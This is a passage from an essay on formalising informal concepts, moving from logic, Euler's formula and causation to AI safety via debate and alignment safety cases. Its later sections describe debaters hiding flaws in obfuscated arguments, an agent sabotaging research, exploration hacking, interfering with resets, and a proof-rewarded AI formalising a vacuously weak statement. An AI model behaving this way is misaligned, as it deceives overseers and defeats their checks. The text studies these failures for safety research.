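Write D for the formulas that the rules prove, Val for the valid ones and V for those that are true of every set. Then

D ⊆ Val ⊆ V ⊆ D

where ⊆ means "lies inside". The chain ends where it started, so the three collections must be the same. The informal concept was squeezed between two exact ones, and a theorem closed the gap. Kreisel never had to say exactly what "whatever we take it to be about" covers.

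In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), Timothy Chow objected to calling such an argument a proof, because someone has to affirm the relationship between the informal concept and the two formal ones, and that step isn't mathematics. He is right about Kreisel's first two steps and about Turing's list of limits. But judging whether a valid formula must be true of sets is much easier than judging a whole definition of validity at once.

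The squeeze also needs a theorem, and often there isn't one. Second-order logic, which can make general statements about properties as well as things, has no complete set of rules, so the last step of the argument fails. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes raise a different difficulty, using Aristotle's theory of syllogisms. Logicians have interpreted the theory with several kinds of mathematical structure, so anyone who wants to squeeze Aristotle's idea of validity needs a reason to choose one kind over the others.

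Kreisel first narrowed the concept of "follows from" to a formula being true whatever it is about, much as Carnap recommended, so he didn't capture everything people mean by the phrase, either. If a ball is red, it follows that it is coloured, but no rule of logic proves this, because it depends on what "red" means.

Turing's argument has almost the same structure. A clerk can do anything a table specifies, everything a clerk does stays within the limits, and any procedure within the limits has a table. A similar argument for "what humans want" would need one exact condition that guarantees an outcome is wanted, another that every wanted outcome meets, and a proof that the two are equivalent. The absence of human extinction might serve as the second condition, but it is very hard to think of a candidate for the first.

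### Euler's formula and its counterexamples

In many cases, people don't agree on the limits of a concept until they have tried to prove something about it. The philosopher Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, illustrated this with a dialogue in which a teacher and students discuss polyhedra, solids with flat faces. Leonhard Euler had noticed in the 1750s that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

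V − E + F = 2

This gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 for a cube and 5 − 8 + 5 = 2 for a square-based pyramid.

The class studies a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Suppose the cube is hollow and made of rubber. We remove one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. With one face gone, we need to show that V − E + F is 1, and for the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. We then draw a diagonal across each remaining face to divide it into triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Next we take away the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each time, we lose either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, and the total stays the same in both cases. For the last triangle, the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

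The students then produce counterexamples. A cube with a smaller cubic hole inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame, with joints running diagonally across its corners, has four faces on the front, four on the back, four around the outside and four around the inside. It gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

Lakatos lists several ways to respond. One is to surrender and give up the formula. Another, which he calls monster-barring, is to insist that the hollow cube was never a real polyhedron. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) explains that monsters are objects nobody had in mind when they proposed the conjecture. Someone might define a polyhedron as a single surface, which excludes the hollow cube because it has an inner surface and an outer one. The picture frame has only one surface, so excluding it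 requires another clause in the definition. The formula survives only because the definition changes whenever a counterexample appears.

Exception-barring keeps the original meaning of "polyhedron" and restricts the claim. A cautious student might claim the formula only for convex solids, which have no dents. That is safe but excludes more solids than necessary. If we cut a small cube out of one corner of a larger one, the result has a dent and still gives 14 − 21 + 9 = 2.

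In monster-adjustment, someone reinterprets the counterexample so that it no longer contradicts the claim. One star-shaped solid gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if we count as its faces twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another. If we count only the triangles visible from outside, it has 60 faces and gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. The proof relied on an unstated assumption, or lemma, that every polyhedron can be stretched flat once a face is removed. A picture frame can't be, and neither can the hollow cube. In what Lakatos called lemma-incorporation, the lemma becomes a condition of the theorem, so that the formula holds for solids that can be stretched flat this way.

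The proof also had a hidden assumption that a diagonal drawn across a face always divides it in two. If a small cube sits in the middle of a larger cube's top face, the solid gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, although it can be stretched flat. What remains of the top face is a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge leaves it in one piece. The line adds an edge without adding a face, so the proof fails at the step with the diagonals.

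In the dialogue, the students eventually call any polyhedron that satisfies the formula "Eulerian". *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the word turned out to describe an important class, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere, even though defining it this way looks like giving up. This needs the condition about faces, because a picture frame *without* joints has ring-shaped faces on the front and back and satisfies the formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2), but can't be deformed into a sphere.

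Mathematicians later found a formula that covers the counterexamples. For a single closed surface with ordinary faces, V − E + F is 2 minus twice the number of tunnels, so the picture frame, which has one tunnel, gives 0. The hollow cube has two surfaces with no tunnels, and each contributes 2, for a total of 4.

This history counts against insisting on the right definition before starting work, because nobody could have stated the important conditions until the proof had failed on some example. But the students could locate the hidden assumptions only because Cauchy's argument had definite steps, so the history doesn't support staying informal either.

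### Who broke the bottle

Judea Pearl's causal models give an exact meaning to the difference between observing something and causing it. In these models, each variable has an equation that determines its value from others. For example, air pressure determines both the reading on a barometer and whether there is a storm. To find out what would happen if someone forced the needle to "fair", we replace the barometer's equation with that value and leave the others alone. The storm still comes, because air pressure determines it and the needle doesn't. Scientists in many fields now use this way of distinguishing observing from causing.

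We can use a model of this kind to work out what would happen if someone intervened, but not yet to decide whether one particular event caused another, such as whether David's smoking caused his cancer. Philosophers call this actual causation. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B wouldn't have happened without A. In a well-known counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so according to the test her throw didn't cause the bottle to break, although it obviously did.

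Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases. It allows us to apply the but-for test in imagined circumstances. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken only because of Suzy, so her throw counts as a cause. Further conditions prevent the same reasoning from making Billy's throw a cause.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a problem with the 2001 definition. In their example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots. C obviously killed the prisoner. But if B had shot and C hadn't, the prisoner's death would have depended on A loading the gun. Under the 2001 definition, A therefore caused the death, even though B never fired the gun.

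In 2005, Halpern and Pearl revised the definition to also require that the effect still occur when only some of the imagined changes are made. If only C's action is changed, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A no longer counts as a cause.

In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, which an assassin had planned to poison before changing his mind. Under the revised definition, the antidote caused the employer to survive, because it would have made the difference if there had been poison. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) added a theory of what normally happens to deal with problems like this. Halpern called the gap it filled "a serious defect", and also showed that a mathematical property he and Pearl had claimed for the 2005 definition didn't hold.

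Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the definition again. Something is now an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

- Both of them happened.
- For some set of other variables, if we freeze these at the values they actually had and change the cause, the event doesn't happen.
- No smaller part of the cause would be enough to meet the other conditions.

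In the bottle story, Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whichever other facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause. The definition also gives the expected answers about the unfired gun and the unnecessary antidote, and we don't have to imagine that B shot or that there was poison.

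But a small change to the bodyguard story creates a problem for the definition. Suppose the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Under all three versions, the antidote caused the victim to survive. Most people would disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern again needed the theory of normality to handle this case.

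Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a forest, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Under the 2015 definition, neither is a cause on its own, though together they are. If we add variables that record whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a cause. Halpern thinks this is an advantage, because including these variables shows that we care how the fire started. But two people who agree about the fire and the definition can still disagree about the cause if they choose different variables.

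Halpern wrote that he would ideally have proved one of the versions to be the right definition, but knew of no convincing way to argue this for any definition. He hoped at most to show that his was useful, which is close to Carnap's view. It has been useful. For example, someone who wants to know whether an applicant's gender affected a loan decision through salary, or through prejudice about reliability, can hold one fixed and see whether the other still makes a difference.

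Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, revised the definition again to cover causes such as "A or B" and statements about what people believe, which earlier versions could not handle. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) uses a separately stated definition by de Lima and Lorini, which is equivalent to Halpern's as long as no variable affects itself through a loop. This equivalence is reassuring about the mathematics, but equivalent definitions can share a fault, so Gödel's doubts about Church apply here too. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the cycle of proposals and counterexamples as ongoing.

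### Labelling speculation

Calculus worked for well over a century before it had secure foundations. To find how fast *x*² grows, its inventors increased *x* by an infinitely small amount *o*. The square grows by 2*xo* + *o*², and dividing by *o* gives 2*x* + *o*. They then dropped the *o* to get 2*x*. In 1734 George Berkeley objected that they treated *o* as nonzero when they divided by it and then as zero when they dropped it. He was right, but the answers agreed with known areas and with the motion of planets, so people kept using the method. In the nineteenth century, Cauchy, Karl Weierstrass and others replaced infinitesimals with limits, and in the 1960s Abraham Robinson gave infinitesimals themselves a rigorous basis. The informal method sometimes led to false results. In 1821 even Cauchy claimed that a convergent sum of infinitely many continuous functions is always continuous, and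 Niels Abel soon found an exception.

In 1993 Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics*, proposed a way to welcome physicists' striking but unproved conjectures in geometry while keeping them separate from proven results. They wanted authors to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and ideally to put a word like "speculative" in the title. They also wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof, because they thought nobody would otherwise bother to finish work that someone else had already claimed.

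They supported this with two cautionary examples. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result that Jaffe was also working on. When no proof had appeared two years later, Jaffe and two colleagues returned to the problem and eventually proved the result in two ways. Dobrushin and Minlos then retracted their announcement.

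Jaffe and Quinn did not object to arguments of the form "if A is true, then X, Y and Z follow", where A is a famous unproved conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a precise claim about where a certain function equals zero, so everyone knows exactly what the many results that depend on it assume. Two people who write "assume value learning is solved" may be assuming different things, even though it looks like the same kind of premise.

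The journal published replies the following year. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Atiyah agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but thought the proposals would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He cited Euler's use of wildly divergent series as a case where inspiration overcame a lack of rigour. Jaffe and Quinn had used the eighteenth century as a warning, because casual reasoning about series had caused many problems. Both descriptions are fair, since Euler was very good at judging which results to trust and some of the people who copied his methods were not.

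Saunders Mac Lane recalled a 1982 conversation with Michael Atiyah about how each of them worked. Mac Lane started with the definitions he needed, then worked with them to see what might be true. Atiyah thought hard about a vague situation, tried to guess what he might find, and reached definitions only at the end. Mac Lane suggested that the difference came partly from their fields, algebra and geometry, and noted that they agreed completely on the goal of theorems with proofs. Both were outstanding mathematicians, so their example suggests that there is no single correct time to formalise.

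The historian Jeremy Gray pointed out that people label their work as speculation only if they think it is. As far as he knew, everyone in the cautionary tales had done their best to publish correct statements, so they wouldn't have used the label. Armstrong's advice has a similar problem, since people can't state an assumption they are unaware of.

Jaffe and Quinn blamed the slow start of topology on Henri Poincaré, who they said had claimed too much and proved too little. Morris Hirsch doubted this. He answered that Poincaré was as rigorous as he could be by the standards of his time, and that he promptly repaired mistakes when a young Danish mathematician pointed them out. René Thom confirmed what Jaffe and Quinn had written about him. He said that after winning the Fields Medal he had given way to his natural tendencies, with eventually disastrous results. He had also come to see rigour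 as relative to what readers already know, but he called labelling an excellent idea.

The physicist Albert Schwarz wanted more than one label for unproved statements, because some are wild guesses and others are almost certain. In 1987 he had conjectured that the Jones polynomial, which helps tell knots apart, came from quantum field theory. A year later, Edward Witten supported this with a brilliant but non-rigorous argument. Schwarz complained that his own guess and Witten's result would both count as conjectures under Jaffe and Quinn's scheme.

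In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied to their critics, including Thurston, who had defended informal understanding. They observed that few of these critics had been troubled by the problem themselves. Exceptionally able mathematicians can tell which parts of a speculative paper to trust, but everyone else relies on the published record, including people who work far from the main centres or read the paper decades later.

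Thurston also cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to show that experts can recognise a correct proof from its main ideas, long before anyone checks the details. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that by December 1993 the details were in doubt. The experts had been right about the approach, but the proof they first believed had a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994 after about a year.

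### What the successes had in common

Turing, Kreisel and, in his work on information, Shannon each chose a narrow concept, found requirements that people could accept one at a time, and proved that only one candidate met them all. Euler's formula and calculus had a different advantage, because people could test their ideas against something other than a definition, such as a step in a proof or the known area of a shape.

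Actual causation does not yet have a settled formal definition. Halpern proved that all three versions of his definition agree about but-for causes. Beyond those cases, researchers mainly test a definition by whether it matches people's judgements about particular stories, and these judgements can shift with what seems normal. A new story can always provide a counterexample, and nobody has a list of requirements that would show when a definition is good enough.

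Carnap's own largest project had a similar problem. He spent decades trying to explicate the idea of how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Suppose we draw *n* balls from an urn that contains balls of *k* colours, and *s* of them are red. His requirements led to this formula for the probability that the next ball is red:

(*s* + λ/*k*) / (*n* + λ)

The number λ sets how slowly the probabilities change with experience. If there are two colours and three of the four balls drawn so far are red, the probability that the next ball is red is 0.75 if λ is 0, about 0.67 if λ is 2, and 0.55 if λ is 16. The formula was exact and simple, and its requirements seemed reasonable, but they didn't determine λ and so allowed infinitely many answers.

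If we collect examples by asking which formal definitions everyone now uses, we will find only successes. One of Altair's critics made the same complaint about elegant theories in physics. To estimate how often formalisation works, we would also have to count the definitions that people proposed and dropped. One of these was the "causal beam", Pearl's first attempt at defining actual causation, which inspired the later versions but was dropped because of problems. People who argue about formalisation seldom mention it, though they constantly mention Turing.

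The successes also look quicker in hindsight than they were. Turing's paper took him about a year, but mathematicians had been following step-by-step methods for thousands of years and agreed about nearly all of them. Kreisel's argument is only a few lines long, but it depends on a theorem that logicians proved more than two thousand years after Aristotle. Anyone trying to define human values in the same way would start with less agreement about which answers are right.

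## What precise assumptions have bought in AI safety arguments

Debate, the training method that Krueger wanted to test in 2018, started from a theorem about ideal debaters. Over the next eight years, researchers replaced the theorem's assumptions several times, usually after someone noticed that real systems couldn't meet them. Each change took work and changed what they could conclude, so the history of debate helps show when that work is worthwhile.

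### Optimal debaters and a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that this class is far larger than the class of problems the judge could solve alone.

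A small game shows why the judge can do so little. Alice and Bob take turns to remove one or two matches from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last match wins. Alice moves first and claims that she can always win on her second turn. In symbols, her claim is

∃x ∀y ∃z: x + y + z = 4

where x, y and z are each 1 or 2, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice argues for the claim, so she chooses x and z, and Bob chooses y. If she takes one match, she can take two when he takes one, and one when he takes two. A judge who knows nothing about strategy only has to add up three numbers at the end. With three matches the claim would be false, and Bob could prove it by taking whatever Alice left.

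With a hundred moves instead of three, there would be more than 10^30 ways to play, and the judge would still check only one of them. That one game is good evidence about the rest only if both players chose their moves well. The theorem follows because every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game of this kind, in which the players alternate moves and the final condition is quick to check.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes there are below some limit. There are 25 below 100. If Alice says 26, she has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after about seven rounds they are arguing about a single number. If that number is 91, the judge checks that it is 7 × 13, and Alice loses.

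The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The judge applies a fixed test to the debate and never makes a mistake in applying it.
- Passing the test is the same as being right.
- The debaters have unlimited computing power.
- Both debaters play optimally.

Irving and colleagues didn't claim that people and machines meet these conditions. They called the link with complexity theory an analogy, and said that debate's success depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. One of their worries was that people might believe whatever they want to hear.

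"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. But a debater can't lie about a revealed pixel, whereas it can lie about most of the evidence in a spoken argument.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

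In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice miscounted. This is easy for numbers below 100, but for numbers with hundreds of digits the calculation would take impossibly long. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

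They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test can prove that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claiming that it is prime picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false. But if the honest debater could always tell which, they could narrow the range until they found a factor, which nobody knows how to do. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest one's proof.

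Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the two arguments look so different. The arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. You make such an argument by repeatedly adding claims that are probably true if your answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. If your answer is wrong, about half the claims are false, and with enough false claims you can defend almost anything. Neither you nor your opponent knows which claims are false.

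"Optimal play" turned out to mean either the best move there is or the best move a debater can find. The theorem needs the first, but training can produce at most the second. Barnes and Christiano had never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped a system could use its own clever concepts to find the right part of a huge argument. They now thought this too optimistic. They concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only answers that have a proof short enough to check in polynomial time, using some randomness.

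People had already pointed out that optimal play could be too hard to compute. The experiments showed that this problem comes up often in ordinary language, and in a form that is hard to distinguish from honest argument.

The same experiments showed that a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant, which Barnes and Christiano compared to the motte and bailey. For example, "the treatment is safe" might mean that nobody died or that nobody had any side effects, depending on which part of the argument came under attack. In their remedy, cross-examination, the organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the debate is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. This makes the speaker settle on one meaning, which gives much of what Armstrong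 wanted without any mathematics.

### Assuming less about the debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets.

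Suppose a model drafts a 300-page contract and writes out its reasons for every clause. An opposing model looks for a faulty step and points to one on page 212. A person then has to check only that step. Obfuscation doesn't help the first model, because it has to write out every step in full and its opponent can examine them all.

The drawback is that somebody must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. An expert who recognises the answer from long experience may not be able to do this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even if a machine's own calculation is short, the version that humans can judge may be far too long to produce. The debaters must also be able to predict how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought that language models have already learned a good deal about this from their training.

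To avoid writing everything out, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the debaters different jobs. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick an estimate that Bob got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. In the original game, Bob would have to pick one, and nine times out of ten he would pick a true one and lose. In the new game, he says that each claim has a one in ten chance of being false. Alice will probably choose one of the nine true claims, where his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides a flaw the same way at the next level, he will be off by about a hundredth. Her reward depends on the size of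 his error, so she gains very little by hiding flaws.

An honest Alice can be confident of winning under two conditions. She has to know the answer to every smaller claim she might have to defend, and her argument has to be stable. If each of the smaller answers has at most a probability ε of being wrong, an argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 66 of 99 studies did. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 had found the drug effective, a single error would be enough and ρ would be 50. An argument with 50 steps that all have to be true also has a ρ of 50.

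Brown-Cohen and colleagues need these conditions only to guarantee that honest arguments win. Without them, Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice from doing well on average. If the conditions fail, the protocol therefore rejects some good arguments but doesn't start accepting bad ones. Someone who just assumed "the arguments are robust" couldn't tell which kind of failure to expect.

Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice, provided that she splits each claim into a small number of parts. If she splits it into *q* parts, the bound on the computing power he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. Because the guarantee is an average over many questions, Alice might still get away with lying about a few of them.

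### What the work of 2026 added

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol that covers the same stable arguments as the 2025 protocol but works for each question separately, not just on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas Bob's strategy in the 2025 protocol depended on Alice's.

In the new protocol, Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or choose one of her claims to examine further. If she says that 66 of 99 studies support her when most do not, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random choice finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If the argument has three such levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom in about one debate in 64. Over 300 debates, he would have about a 99 per cent chance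 of catching her at least once. Checking every claim at the bottom would take 99³, or nearly a million, checks.

Li and colleagues then proved that nobody can do much better without assuming more about people. Their paper, like the earlier ones, treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that a protocol can get a person's verdict on any question but can't use any pattern in the verdicts. Under that assumption, the number of human judgements required grows as fast for every protocol as it does for theirs, so a faster method would have to change the assumption.

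*How to Avoid Debate* (Li et al., 2026) changes a different part of the design by using only one AI system to persuade the judge. It extends methods for checking a computation to computations that consult human judgement. These methods work without a competing system if the computation can tolerate a few wrong human answers, or if the answers have a special algebraic structure. Competition had seemed necessary because the best-known theorems about a single persuader fail when the judge relies on a black box.

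It is less clear whether real systems satisfy the assumptions. The theory of prover-estimator debate assumes that debaters respond almost optimally to each other and that training rewards them accurately. In 2026, researchers who trained language models of limited size to play the game reported that both assumptions systematically failed.

Simpler debates have had mixed results. *When does debate help a weak judge?* used coding and logic problems because a program could check the answers. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed and could give reasons. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. Debate gave more accurate rewards in three of the five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports encouraging results, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through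 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title.

The last of these, at least in its single-judge version, used a different game from the one in the theorem. It assigned each debater a statement to defend and did not allow either to concede. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose what to argue, even if both chose the same answer, so that neither would have to lie. If an experiment that makes one debater defend a falsehood fails, the failure is evidence against that game and only indirectly against the one Irving and colleagues proposed.

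The experiments also test a weaker claim than the theorems prove. A theorem gives conditions under which honest debaters win almost every time, but most experiments test whether debate improves on some alternative. One researcher, discussing studies with human judges, preferred to ask whether the judges reached the right answer with very high reliability, a standard that improvement in three cases out of five would not meet.

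None of the theorems helps if the judge is systematically wrong, because they all treat the judge's answers as correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises this problem for human judges. Some risks would remain even with a perfect judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules may still disclose unwanted information in the transcript. For example, a debater could win an argument about a bridge by truthfully explaining how to make it collapse.

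### A safety case with empty boxes

To use any of these theorems, a company would have to connect it to a particular system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, tried to write down what that would take. They imagine an AI company with an agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. It works for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The company wants to show that the agent won't sabotage the research. The argument has four main claims:

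- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
- It will continue to do so in use, because the training continues.
- The few mistakes that remain can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim requires a standard of correctness, but the agent's answers can't be checked directly. The argument therefore uses a hypothetical process, M, that works out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge consider all of them. M would take far too much computation to run, but the argument assumes that M's answers are mostly true, so the remaining question is whether debate reproduces them. Krueger's trusted decision process served the same purpose in 2018.

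Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, so they don't have to assume, as Krueger did, that someone has defined human values. This takes Armstrong's second remedy further by choosing a task that requires a much smaller assumption.

They also define honesty precisely, as giving correct answers. This makes the claim easier to test but narrower than it sounds. A paper full of true but misleading statements could meet this definition, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

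The sketch uses a notation in which claims rest on arguments, arguments rest on evidence, and "defeaters" are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Where Buhl and colleagues have no evidence, they leave the box blank. One blank is for stability, because they don't yet know how to show that small errors won't change M's answers. Another is for their view, which they call mostly a hunch, that the main danger in training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They also don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, and describe this as a major gap.

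For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, makes mistakes at a rate of 0.1 per cent, and needs ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. It would make one mistake per run on average. If mistakes were independent, the probability of ten or more in a run would be about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and took 100 bad actions in the hundredth would have the same average. Buhl and colleagues note that the argument fails if the agent can coordinate across runs, for instance by interfering with the resets. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can dispute that specific assumption.

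They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Such an admission is unusual in a document meant to show that a system is safe, but it is useful to outsiders. A regulator who reads the sketch can ask for the missing evidence, instead of having to trust a company that says only "we trained the agent to be honest". According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

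*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for mostly justifying a system after it has been built, whereas in safety-critical industries a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout the system's life. If the case for an offline research agent is finished only when the agent is ready, the company may learn that the datacentre needed a different design only once changing it is expensive. The company might also connect the agent to the internet later without updating the document, even though the safety case's fourth claim depends on the agent being offline.

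### Guarantees and the models behind them

Some researchers want a quantitative safety guarantee, not only a structured argument. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that give an AI system such a guarantee using three components: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states the property we want; and a verifier, which provides assurance that the system has that property according to the world model.

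Suppose that in the world model for an insulin pump, each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by at most 2 points. The specification is that blood sugar stays above 4. If the patient starts at 10, the verifier can prove that two units are safe, because 10 − 2 × 2 is 6, and that three may not be.

Now suppose the patient goes for a run, which makes each unit lower blood sugar by 4. Two units bring it down to 2. The proof is still valid, but the world model left out exercise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that the model cover every relevant effect of the system and err on the side of caution where possible. A cautious model would assume that each unit lowers blood sugar by 4. The verifier would then allow only one unit, which is safe for the runner but too little for a patient who stays at home.

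A commenter on formal methods in alignment raised the general objection that using them doesn't test the assumptions, but still saw a use for them. A researcher could formally assume that a certain kind of training never produces strategic behaviour, which is almost certainly not justifiable but would be a starting point. The commenter suggested a table listing every assumption that each approach to alignment needs. Progress would mean replacing broad assumptions with better-supported ones. Research on debate has roughly followed this pattern, moving from an assumption of unlimited computing power to one about complete written arguments, and then to one about stability.

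In another discussion, a researcher who had worked on formal methods in the 1990s recommended writing the proof and the program together, so that the specification guides the design. The researcher suggested proving a few useful safety properties, because specifying all human goals in one step would be pretty useless. A critic replied that even those properties are incredibly hard to specify for an advanced AI. In the critic's experience, hardly anyone pays for formal verification unless lives are at stake, as with aeroplanes, and even then many clients don't think it was worth it.

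The example of aeroplanes may support both of them. The researcher pointed out that most of the code in a modern aeroplane runs the entertainment, and that engineers keep the much smaller safety-critical part separate. This separation helps make proofs possible because it isolates a part small enough to specify. The offline datacentre has a similar purpose, although an agent that writes research papers is much harder to describe than a flight control system.

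### When a machine writes the proof

Computers are reducing the effort that proofs require. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had one of their main theorems about doubly-efficient debate checked in Lean, the language that Commelin's team used for Scholze's theorem. AI systems can now also write many proofs, as Tao said in his 2026 talk. If this continues, the effort of proof will no longer be a strong reason to leave an argument informal.

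A proof checker is good at catching mistakes in reasoning. In the July 2026 version of their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how they had defined stability. The definition used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one claim is given the others, and the corrected one uses the probability of each claim on its own. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. A complete proof in Lean would presumably have exposed it sooner, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

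But a proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its payment software never overdraws an account. Someone asks an AI system to formalise this, and it writes that the balance minus the payment is always at least zero. If it uses Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the statement is true whatever the software does, because Lean defines subtraction on these numbers so that the result is never below zero. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0. The system proves the statement in one line and the checker accepts the proof, but the software may still pay out 5 from an account that holds 3.

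A programmer who knows Lean would notice this at once, but one such slip would be much harder to see in a specification of several hundred definitions. The danger is greater if the AI system is rewarded for successful proofs, because a statement that is too weak is usually easier to prove than the one the bank wanted. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the checker's acceptance of a proof as the proxy.

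To guard against this, the bank can give the formal statement to someone who hasn't seen the original request and ask them to explain it in English. It can also test the statement on cases with known answers, including some that ought to fail. If the specification allows a payment of 5 from a balance of 3, for example, it is wrong. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the human time these checks take and, if anything, will give people more formal statements to read.

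The same limit applies to the debate theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised. Lean can confirm that an honest debater wins given an "oracle" that answers questions, but not that a tired person reading a long contract behaves like that oracle.

### When the extra work paid

Precision helped most where people relied on a premise that someone else would supply. Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case around a debate protocol that hadn't been published yet. They could do this because they specified that the protocol needed a proof that it reproduces M's answers despite obfuscated arguments. They also expected the same structure to work with other protocols. If they had written only "assume debate works", readers could not have told whether a later protocol was good enough.

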